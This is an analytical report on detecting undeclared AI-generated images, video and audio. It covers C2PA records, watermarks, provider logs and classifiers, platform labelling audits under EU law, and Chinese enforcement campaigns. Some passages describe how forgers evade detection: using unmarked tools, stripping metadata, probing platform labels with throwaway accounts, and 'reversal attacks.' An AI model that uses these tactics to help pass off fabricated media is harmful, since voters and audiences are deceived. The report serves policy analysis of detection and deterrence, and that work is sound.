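Anyone who has the file can read its metadata. A public checker from OpenAI, for example, accepts an image, audio file or PDF and looks for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks from OpenAI's own tools. The sample result on OpenAI's developer page *Content provenance* shows the company that signed the record, the model, and the time of generation to the second.

A valid signature is strong evidence of origin, because only someone with the signing key could have issued the record, but it doesn't prove that the content is true. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) points out that viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

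Metadata mostly fails by going missing. The mayoral video may have lost its record at upload, without its maker trying to hide anything.

A mark can also mislead people who read too much into it. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* explains that a positive result means the content was "generated by, or exported from" the company's tools. A genuine recording could therefore carry a mark because somebody cleaned it up with an AI tool. Young and colleagues warn of deliberate "reversal attacks," which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. A politician caught on a real recording would benefit from a copy that tested positive for AI. The report recommends that checking tools show where in a file the edits are.

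### Watermarks

A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal and calculates how often a match that strong would turn up in content with no watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes this result as a p-value. Whoever runs the detector decides how small the p-value must be to count as a detection. With a threshold of 0.1%, about one unmarked file in a thousand tests positive.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's image watermark that Google offers to partner companies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the watermark's detector identified 99.72% of marked images under the worst-case transformations in the test, compared with 83.37% for the next best method (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The transformations were everyday changes to pictures, such as compression, rather than deliberate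 attempts to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. The 99.72% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the watermark can be detected after someone has tried to remove it.

Text watermarks are weaker. A model can watermark a story by favouring some acceptable words over others without harming the result, but it has less freedom when writing code. A fake quotation in a social media post would usually be short enough to fall under the EU code's exemption for text under 200 tokens.

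Checking for a watermark requires the matching detector. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo reports that it accepts images, video and audio and recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and South Korea's Kakao. Google limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks, so the tool suits a journalist checking one clip but not a regulator who wants to screen every video posted in the week before an election.

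The detection tool that the EU's code requires can be a published specification, a program or an online service, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). But Young and colleagues warn that a public watermark detector can help attackers, and they want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before releasing one.

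### What a clean result is worth

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose the journalist thinks the mayoral video is as likely to be AI-made as genuine, the test wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked files, and 40% of fakes like this one still carry a detectable mark. A positive result then raises the probability that the video is AI-made from 50% to 99.8%, while a negative result lowers it only to 38%.

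Deceivers can make a negative result even less informative by choosing unmarked tools. If only 5% of their fakes carry a detectable mark, a positive result still means a 98% probability of AI origin, but a negative one leaves that probability at 49%, almost the same as before the test. A negative result does not prove that a recording is genuine in either case, and Rijo reports that the SynthID Detector's help page carries a similar caution.

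Tools that add no mark were easy to find in the early-2025 test of 50 image generators, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that many toolmakers have little incentive to add one. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Rijo, but its marks don't help detect fakes made with tools that don't add them.

Undeclared AI content is hardest to detect when it comes from openly downloadable models. A separate program adds SynthID's watermark to an image after the model generates it, so a company can use the watermark with any generator, but a downloaded model doesn't include it.

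### Providers' records

A provider that keeps logs or fingerprints of its output can search them for a suspect file, even if the file no longer carries its mark. A fingerprint can still match after someone has altered the content. A journalist has to ask the provider for this search, and a regulator may have to demand it.

That tolerance makes fingerprint matches less certain, because a method loose enough to recognise an altered copy can also confuse two similar files. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot give high-confidence results and are expensive to use at scale, but are valuable to investigators who examine serious cases by hand. They modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet* reports that only 20 reached high confidence, all of which required either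 a valid C2PA record or a watermark that led to a stored copy of one. The Microsoft team wants public tools to show only these results and leave the weaker ones to forensic specialists, so that people don't mistake weak evidence for proof.

The journalist also has to know which company to ask. A watermark narrows the search to one or a few. Without a watermark, the journalist would have to write to every company with a video generator and hope that it kept records. The first draft of the EU's code required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version made both optional.

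### Classifiers on images from the internet

If no mark survives and no provider has a record, detection depends on the file itself. Classifiers learn from examples how AI output differs from photographs, and many score above 90% on test images that resemble those examples. Circulating fakes often differ from the examples because they come from newer generators and have passed through phones and social networks.

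Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems:

| Type of system | AI images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional image detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| AI models specialised in image forensics (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% |
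| General-purpose AI models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Best single system (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All ten conventional detectors had lower balanced accuracy on the newer collection of images than on eight earlier ones. This measure averages the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly accepted, so guessing scores 50%. One detector that averaged 95% on the earlier collections scored 61% on the newer one. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the 24 systems classified the image as real, so running several of them would often produce the same wrong answer.

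General-purpose models did best partly because they used context. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire on the basis that the sign had survived the wildfire, and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train because it had a visible mark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the researchers cropped captions and surrounding material from 126 posts, the general-purpose models' average catch rate on those posts fell by 12.8 percentage points. The mayoral video would offer such a model little useful context, because nothing on the public record contradicts a private conversation.

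Even these results may overstate how well the detectors work, because the collection contains only fakes that somebody had already exposed, and some of the models may have been trained on the images.

Poor performance on unfamiliar generators isn't inevitable. The detector in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) learned from the output of a single generator and scored 95% to 98% on collections of images from the internet, where most rival detectors scored 46% to 75%. Yu and colleagues did not test this detector, but the one that fell to 61% in their test had scored 91% to 99% on four earlier collections from the internet. High scores of this kind may therefore not carry over to fakes made to deceive.

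### Compression and small edits

Most platforms compress what users upload, and the effect on detectors is hard to predict. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured the chance that a detector gives a random AI image a higher score than a random photograph. Heavy compression lowered that chance from 82.5% to 77.6% for one detector but raised it from 74.0% to 76.2% for a variant with one component changed.

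Average scores can also hide large changes on single images. The detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) gave the typical image almost the same score across eight ways of saving the file, but 33% of images crossed its threshold after at least one of them. Anyone fined because of such a score could reasonably ask how many times the file had been saved before the test.

Partly edited photographs are even harder to detect. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an article from the Oxford China Policy Lab, states that commercial detectors score 91% on wholly AI-made images but 55% when AI has changed only part of a picture. The same figures appear in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026), but there both are for partly edited photographs.

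One study tested detectors on a mix of unedited photographs and photographs in which AI had replaced one region, usually a small one. Many editing tools leave faint traces across the whole picture, including the parts nobody meant to change. With those traces present, the commercial detector Hive Moderation classified 91.4% of images correctly, and its competitor Sightengine 92.6%. Without traces outside the edited region, the figures fell to 54.8% and 55.5%, though the invented content was the same. Hive caught 83% of the edited images with the traces and 10% without them. Both products had apparently learned to recognise the traces. People also did worse without them, classifying 56.2% of images correctly instead of 63.8%.

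Some ordinary editing software produces pictures without the traces detectors look for, so detection can fail even against someone unskilled. In a small test reported in *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), the detector Hive caught 55 of 100 edited images. The detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* caught 142 of 368, or 39%.

A small edit can make a photograph misleading. Yu and colleagues include a case from the Chinese outlet Dazhong News in which someone submitted a photograph to prove that a fire hazard was gone, but AI had been used to remove two parked vehicles from it. None of the 24 systems they tested both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

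### Human investigation and user reports

A reporter with the original photograph could have settled the fire-hazard case at a glance. Yu and colleagues used such evidence to choose the images in their collection, without using a detector. They accepted an image as AI-made only if its creator had said so, the original had turned up, the image carried a visible mark, or a published investigation had established it.

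Human investigators can prove that a scene never happened, that AI made the recording, or both. For the mayoral video, a journalist could look for the photographs the forger fed into the generator, check where the candidate was on the supposed date, and ask who runs the account. But finding the original of an edited picture may take days, and a fabricated conversation has no original. The candidate's denial is weak evidence because a guilty candidate would deny it too.

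Anyone can easily report a suspicious post, but a report is weak evidence that the post is fake. People are bad at spotting fakes by eye, and a rival's supporters could report a genuine video in bulk. Reports are most useful for deciding what to examine more closely. The fake Biden calls of 2024 were discovered because recipients complained the same evening.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are undeclared fakes and the rest contain no AI content. The classifier catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000 posts, which makes it much better than anything in Yu and colleagues' test. It produces 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

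The same calculation works for measured error rates. The last row uses the SynthID figures and assumes that half of the fakes carry the watermark:

| Method | Fakes caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the example | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Average conventional detector (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2,760 | 114,840 | 2% |
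| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 60.0% | 1.57% | 6,000 | 15,543 | 28% |
| Watermark test, half of fakes marked | 49.9% | 0.1% | 4,986 | 990 | 83% |

The second and third rows are probably too pessimistic. Yu and colleagues chose real photographs of the same subjects as the fakes, and a picture of lunch may be easier to recognise as genuine than a picture of a riot. However, the assumption that half of the fakes carry a watermark may be too optimistic.

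If the platform automatically penalised everyone its classifier flagged, more than five out of six of those people would have done nothing wrong. The platform could require a higher score before flagging a post, but it would then catch fewer fakes and need a larger penalty to deter deceivers. To catch 90% of fakes with 95% of its flags correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one honest post in 2,000.

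A classifier's flags are more reliable when it checks a smaller set of posts with a higher share of fakes, such as posts reported by users. Suppose users reported 100,000 posts, including all 10,000 fakes. A classifier that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts would make 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so two-thirds would be right. Adding a second classifier would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

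Wrongly flagging human work as AI-generated already does some harm. OCPL describes digital artists in China who livestream their work to prove that they made it themselves. People will tolerate more errors when the consequences are milder, so a classifier's score might justify asking a user whether AI made a post, but a fine needs better evidence. China's separate notice for suspected AI content fits this approach fairly well.

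A regulator would first have to show that AI made or altered the particular post. It could do this with a valid signed record, a watermark result with a known false-positive rate, a match in a provider's records, the original photograph or an admission by the maker. The evidence should come from the earliest copy available, because later copies may have lost marks or picked up new ones. The regulator would also need to show that the post had no label when it went up, prove any other elements of the labelling offence and link the account to the person charged. A high classifier score might be a reason to ask the platform for the original file before the platform deletes it.

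### Knowing what made it and knowing who

The SynthID researchers distinguish between detecting AI content and establishing its provenance. A perfect classifier would tell the journalist that AI made the mayoral video but not which company's system, let alone which customer. Other methods get closer to a person:

| Evidence | What it reveals about the source | What investigators still need |
|---|---|---|
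| Classifier score | Probably some AI system | The system, the account and the person |
| Watermark | A company, or a group of companies that share the technology | The provider's records |
| OpenAI's signed metadata | The company, the model and the time | The provider's records |
| Metadata under China's rules | The provider and a number for the file | The log entry for that number |
| Match in a provider's log | The account, if the log records it | The person who used the account |

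The last step can fail as well, because a log cannot show who was at the keyboard.

A watermark could in principle identify the account by itself, because it can carry a short code, called the payload. A 30-bit payload has about a billion possible values, enough to give every customer of a very large service a unique code. But Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between payload, image quality and robustness, so a longer code makes the watermark either easier to see or easier to lose.

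Under China's rules, investigators have to take the number in a file's metadata to the provider, whose logs may connect it to a user. Someone who has only the file learns nothing about the user, and the number is lost if the metadata is lost.

All of these schemes face a privacy objection, because they record what everybody makes in order to find the few who deceive. A hacker or a hostile government might get hold of a provider's logs, which would include private jokes, drafts of political leaflets and pictures that people never meant to publish. Secret police could use the logs to identify satirists, just as prosecutors could use them to identify election forgers. An account code inside the content would be worse if outsiders could read it, because every copy would contain it.

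The EU's code requires any logging to be secure and to preserve privacy, but Wilson Sonsini notes that it doesn't explain in detail how. Short retention periods and a rule that only a court can open the logs would answer part of the privacy objection. But universal logging would still mostly record honest users, along with deceivers who act on impulse with whatever app they have, because someone determined to hide can run an open model at home.

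Signing genuine recordings raises the same problem, since a signature can expose the person who made the recording. Microsoft has released a prototype of techniques that let others verify a file's authenticity without learning who signed it. If they work in practice, someone who secretly filmed a mayoral candidate promising a permit could prove the recording was genuine while remaining anonymous.

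## How often platforms catch undeclared AI content

The social network where its maker posted the mayoral video would be the first real check on it. The network receives the file before its own processing strips any metadata. It also sees what else the account does, and it can label or remove a post within minutes without proving anything to a court. A national authority usually hears about a clip only after somebody complains. If the forger made the video at home for his own reasons, the AI Act gives the authority no case against him.

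### What EU law expects of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not order platforms to find undeclared AI content. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Article 34 requires these companies to identify the "systemic risks" their services create, such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, and lists measures they could consider, though a platform could in theory choose others. One listed measure, in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently mark realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video, and to give users an easy way to indicate such content.

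Other EU documents bring this option closer to a duty. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch et al.) cites the Commission's 2024 election guidelines, which recommend clear labels on deepfakes and ask platforms to keep the label when users reshare a post. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed a code of conduct that commits them to proactively detect manipulative AI content. Article 14 of the DSA obliges platforms to enforce their own terms, so a platform that tells creators to declare realistic AI content must enforce that rule. X has no general rule of this kind.

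The DSA's marking measure applies to whatever appears on a platform, regardless of who made it, so it covers people who make fakes at home, whom the AI Act does not regulate. It also covers fakes made without AI, such as video game footage passed off as footage of war. But the DSA does not say what share of fakes a platform must catch, and neither the law nor the public guidance explains how to treat people whose posts a platform labels by mistake. Platforms publish little about their results, so most of what is known comes from outside audits.

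### What the September 2026 audit found

In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for 15 subjects likely to attract harmful fakes, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and for five AI terms such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. At least two people judged each post independently and counted it as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs.

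The sample contained 75 deepfakes under the EU definition. Of these, 32 came from the 100 posts found through AI terms, whose captions often revealed the use of AI. The other 43 came from the 400 posts found through risk-related subjects, and 14 of those 43 (33%) had an AI label. The 59 deepfakes with a view count had a median of 160,000 views. Some deepfakes were fabricated war footage, and some were short fake segments inside longer compilation videos.

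The researchers also tested the platforms directly. On 21 September they uploaded the 17 files they had made with ten well-known AI tools and checked 24 hours later for labels. YouTube takes only video, so it received eight files. The table sets those results beside the labels in the full collection of 10,722 posts:

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Share of risk-subject posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels that creators added |
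|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 19% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 11% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 1% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5% | 82% | Unknown |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. Only the files from Google's Gemini got a label on every platform. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and from xAI's Grok, and X missed both files from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company. All the missed files named here carried a C2PA record that a free public checker could read.

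The two Luma files had only a visible watermark, so they come closest to what a careful deceiver would post. The platforms labelled two of the seven Luma uploads and 34 of the other 52. Seven uploads are far too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is in the expected direction.

When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still recognise their companies' files. Only TikTok consistently wrote its label into the downloaded copy. So if someone saves a labelled clip from one network and posts it on another, the file may well no longer show where it came from.

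Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as platform-wide rates or as findings about legal compliance. Their choice of keywords affected what they saw, the counts per platform are small, and all the test uploads came from one account on one day. The differences between platforms are less certain than the overall finding that the platforms miss many files with intact marks.

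### Why 33% is not a detection probability

It is tempting to use the 33% as b, the detection probability in Wu and colleagues' disclosure model, but the figure measures something else.

The paper's abstract describes the 14 labels as platform-applied, but the count includes labels that creators added with the platform's own tool. In the full collection, creators had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. If they also added 40% of the 14 labels on the 43 deepfakes, they would have declared about six. Platforms would then have caught eight of the 37 undeclared deepfakes, or 22%. This is a rough guess, because creators may declare less often on risky subjects. With only 43 cases, even the original 33% (14 of 43) is consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 48%.

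The researchers also missed some fakes. Five posts they had marked as unclear or genuine turned out to carry an AI label. A fake that fooled three specialists probably fooled most users too, and the platforms may also have missed it if its maker removed the marks. If the sample contained another 20 such fakes and none had a label, the labelled share would fall from 22% to 14%.

The audit covered only posts that platforms were still recommending, so it missed fakes they had deleted at upload or pushed out of sight, which lowers its estimate of how often platforms catch undeclared AI content. Large platforms have to report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) analysed the roughly 153 million reports tagged "synthetic media" up to April 2026. About 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion and only 1.4 million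 a label.

Those numbers don't show that platforms catch fakes on an enormous scale and prefer deleting them to labelling them. As Sekwenz points out, the tag does not establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic, and the database counts decisions, not separate posts. Facebook and Instagram account for nearly all of the reports, while Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and YouTube don't seem to use the tag. The database therefore can't be used to correct the 33%. Removal seems uncommon once a deepfake is circulating. Two to four weeks after the researchers collected their sample, four of the 75 deepfakes had disappeared, and the posters may have deleted some of those themselves.

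The audit also can't show when a label appeared, so a label that appeared after a clip's first 150,000 views counts the same as one that appeared at upload.

A detection probability between 10% and 35% seems defensible for undeclared deepfakes that stay online, with the lower end more likely for deceivers who avoid tools that mark their output. At 22%, if a fake is worthless once recognised, the penalty needed to deter a deceiver would be about 3.5 times what the fake could earn, even if every detection led to the penalty.

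### Whether platforms are improving

Earlier audits found that platforms caught very little undeclared AI content themselves. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, looked at the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI content on TikTok had a label or a disclosure in the caption, and creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels. On Instagram, three of 13 AI posts had a label. On TikTok, 17% of videos that mixed real and synthetic footage had a label, compared with 53% of wholly synthetic ones.

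In one example, a YouTube channel disclosed that a clip of a nuclear blast was AI-made, and somebody then reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran.

*Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (AI Forensics, 2025) found that TikTok itself labelled almost none of the posts from heavily automated AI accounts. The report covers 354 of these accounts, which published more than 43,000 posts in a month and drew 4.5 billion views. Only 10% of the accounts labelled their content consistently. By August 2026, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators had added 37% of the labels on TikTok, so the platform now seems to find much more AI content on its own.

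Test uploads suggest progress too. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. TikTok recognised only content made with its own tool. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

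Indicator made its March files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded five files from the same three companies to Instagram, which labelled all five. That is a large improvement on March, even allowing for the tiny second sample. Progress on other platforms has been uneven. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI content in the March test, yet in September it missed the only OpenAI video uploaded to it. Indicator also found that whether a picture was labelled could depend on the device used to upload it.

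All these tests used files whose makers had done nothing to hide their origin, so a platform can raise its score by reading marks more reliably without getting better at finding fakes that have no marks. YouTube's newest system is more relevant to covert misuse. Since May 2026, when a creator doesn't say whether they used AI, YouTube has applied a label if its own signals detect significant photorealistic AI use (YouTube, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues saw a sharp rise in labelled videos among those uploaded to YouTube from July onwards, which they think the new system might explain. Nobody outside the company has measured how many undeclared fakes the system catches or how many genuine videos it flags.

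Advertising looks worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The software flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, 3,379 in all, and only two of those disclosed AI use. If it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary files, about half of the flags would be mistakes, and some of the rest may not need a label. Even so, two disclosures is very few for businesses that are easy to identify and fine.

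### When the only consequence is a label

Platforms that catch undeclared AI content mostly label it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the published policies of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. Thirteen platforms said they label AI content automatically. Only five (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) threatened penalties beyond labeling for people who repeatedly fail to disclose. Enforcement may be stricter or laxer than the written policies, some of which have since changed.

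A first offence on YouTube can carry little penalty. When YouTube announced its disclosure rule in November 2023, it warned that creators who broke it could lose their accounts or advertising income, according to Bond (2023), in *YouTube will label AI-generated videos that look real*. But when YouTube catches a creator once, it adds the label they should have added, and it now states that a label alone changes neither how it recommends a video nor whether the video can earn money.

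In the disclosure model, this means a penalty of zero and no extra loss of value on exposure (p = 0 and k = 1). Someone who declares their AI use earns fv. Someone who hides it earns bfv + (1 − b)v, which is higher by

(1 − b)(1 − f)v

This difference is positive whenever detection is imperfect (b below 1) and a label leaves the creator worse off (f below 1). Better detection shrinks the advantage of hiding AI content but can't reverse it. So a rule backed only by automatic labels never makes declaring AI content more profitable than hiding it, for deceivers or anyone else.

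For many creators, the advantage of hiding AI use is small enough to ignore. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, which suggests an f close to 1 and helps to explain why so many people declare their AI use without much pressure. Someone who forges a secret recording, however, has the most to gain from hiding the use of AI.

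Automatic labels also let a forger test which files a platform will catch. Rijsbosch and colleagues needed only an empty account and 24 hours to learn which files each platform would label, and a forger can do the same with a throwaway account. If a label appears, the forger can strip the file of its AI markers or switch to another tool, then post the unlabeled version from their main account. A platform could make this harder by delaying its labels, but the clip would then spread without a warning until the label appeared.

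YouTube makes covert use even easier by letting creators change a video's disclosure status themselves if they think its system has misidentified the video. Someone who used an unmarked tool can therefore remove a correct label. The label is permanent only in a few cases where the evidence is strong, such as when the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or its C2PA record shows that AI generated all of it. This is fair to honest creators. Gao and colleagues had found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal against a mistaken AI label.

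### What lost income and removal add

On 3 March 2026, during the war with Iran, X announced that creators in its revenue-sharing programme would lose that income for 90 days for posting undisclosed AI-made videos of armed conflict, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes that this was X's first disclosure rule for any kind of AI content. X planned to spot violations through metadata and Community Notes, the corrections its users write.

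X's 90-day suspension was aimed at creators' earnings. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that about 99% of the accounts sharing AI war footage were trying to game the payment system, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. UNB also quotes an estimate that X pays $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users, and reports that creators need five million impressions in three months to qualify. If every impression counted, an account at that threshold would lose $40 to $60 during a suspension, while a fake with two million views would earn it $16 to $24. With a one-third chance of detection, the penalty needed in the model is twice the fake's value, or $32 to $48. On these rough figures, the suspension could deter a single fake if X imposed it every time it detected one.

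An account that relies on such videos should face a higher risk of suspension. If X had a one-in-three chance of catching each undeclared fake, independently of the others, an account that posted ten would have a 98% chance of being suspended at least once.

Early evidence shows little deterrence. Within two weeks of the crackdown, Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) quoted Joe Bodnar, who monitors disinformation at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, as seeing no sign that it had dissuaded creators. X did not answer when the news agency AFP asked how many accounts had lost their income. One paid account ignored Bier's request to label an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, and the post stayed up and passed two million views. In a sample Indicator examined, every account that had received a Community Note for misleading war footage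 had the paid tick that the programme requires.

Two weeks is too short to judge a 90-day penalty, and nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without it. Still, the large number of fakes from accounts that X can identify and already pays suggests that X was catching far fewer than one in three, or often not acting on those it caught. A modest penalty should most easily deter accounts motivated by money, so a count of X's suspensions would be better evidence about deterrence than another audit of labels.

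The mayoral forger never expected to earn anything from his clip, so he has no income from it to lose, but its removal could hurt him. Eleven of the platforms in Gao and colleagues' study say they remove AI content that breaks their other rules, such as those on impersonation or misinformation, or restrict the account that posted it. Removing a video stops it from persuading anyone else, while labelling it may leave about half of its effect intact.

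When detection is poor, removing undeclared AI clips reduces a forger's expected gain only a little more than labelling them does. Suppose a platform has a 22% chance of recognising a clip as soon as it is uploaded, and a label halves the clip's value to the forger. The forger can then expect 89% of the clip's full value if the platform labels the clips it catches, and 78% if it removes them. The gap widens as detection improves.

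User reports can improve detection because they direct a platform to a particular clip. Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that in September 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company to prioritise AI content when people report it. The candidate's campaign would certainly report the mayoral video, probably within the hour, and a reviewer who saw it that evening could still label or remove it with nine days of the campaign left.

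## Enforcement in China since September 2025

Chinese platforms often delete undeclared AI videos and penalise the accounts that posted them, because the government orders platforms to look for such content. Platforms elsewhere usually just label the videos they catch. Chinese officials also run repeated campaigns against everyone bound by the labelling rules, from companies that make AI tools to people who post the output. If active enforcement can discourage people from hiding their use of AI, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

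Two agencies carry out most of the enforcement, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs campaigns called Qinglang, or "clear and bright", aimed mainly at AI companies, app stores and platforms. The Ministry of Public Security pursues individuals who use AI to spread false information. In a typical campaign, the CAC tells platforms what to look for, the platforms delete posts and penalise accounts, and the CAC announces the totals with a few examples.

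### What the official totals include

The CAC has announced at least eight such totals since the labelling rules took effect:

| Announced | Accounts penalised | Items removed | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Over 11,000 | Not given | Impersonation of public figures with AI, in misleading marketing |
| February 2026 | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Unlabelled AI content, including invented stories and impersonation |
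| 3 May 2026 | Over 98,000 | Not given | News without a source, missing AI labels, staged scenes not marked as fiction |
| Mid-May 2026 | Over 68,000 | Over 520,000 | Staged and other short videos that broke the rules, since January |
| 6 July 2026 | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Many kinds of AI misuse, including unregistered models and missing labels |
| 10 July 2026 | Over 21,000 | Over 241,000 | Short videos without a required label, whether for AI or for fiction |
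| 2 September 2026 | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | False information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, harm to minors |
| 6 November 2026 | 3,961 | Over 47,000 | Impersonation of public figures with AI |

Some of these totals probably overlap, so adding them up would count some accounts twice.

The February total comes closest to a count of undeclared AI content. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the February action the first major enforcement China had disclosed under the labelling rules. It covered several of the country's largest platforms, including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. TechNode reported that the violations included impersonating public figures and inventing incidents, so at least some of the accounts were misusing AI covertly. The CAC did not report what share of the accounts did so.

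The May total of 98,000 accounts is much easier to misread, because many of the offences had nothing to do with AI (Li, 2026, *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*). Li reports that the accounts belonged to independent publishers on services such as WeChat and Weibo. The examples of missing AI labels were videos of primates protecting their young from crocodiles and of dogs cooking. A machine-written entry in an OECD incident database, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, nevertheless lists unlabelled AI content as the reason for all 98,000.

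AI is even less prominent in the short-video figures. China Daily's *每日一词* (2026) reported that in May the CAC told platforms to make uploaders choose a content label before publishing. The rule covers staged scenes as well as AI. The July notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), describes people posing as delivery riders, invented family quarrels and a fake rescue of stranded newlyweds, but doesn't describe any of its examples as AI-made. Platforms added or corrected about 1.275 million labels, more than five for every video they removed. This helps viewers and probably teaches careless users how to label their videos, but it barely penalises anyone.

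The two totals in the millions come from separate phases of one campaign. The phase that ended in early July also dealt with unregistered AI models and the deliberate corruption of training data, according to ifeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). The September examples in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) range from faked disaster footage to AI versions of classic novels with altered characters. A label would defeat the purpose of the faked footage but make little difference to the novels, and the CAC doesn't say how many of the 5.61 million items fall into each group.

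The November 2026 total is the smallest in the table and among the most relevant to covert misuse. *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (张, 2026) describes accounts that cloned celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and others that used AI effects to support a rumour that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. But impersonation for profit can be illegal even with a label, so the total doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling rule.

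### Penalties for companies

Chinese regulators have also acted against the companies that make AI tools. In November 2025 they summoned the operators of a group of apps that failed to label their output properly, ordered corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down, as MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported.

In April 2026 regulators turned to ByteDance, which owns Douyin. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) names three products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut outside China), the character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Officials summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and imposed what the CAC called strict penalties on the staff responsible. The CAC announced no fine. A warning does little harm to a company of ByteDance's size,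 but the risk of personal punishment gives managers a reason to care about labels, which a corporate fine might not.

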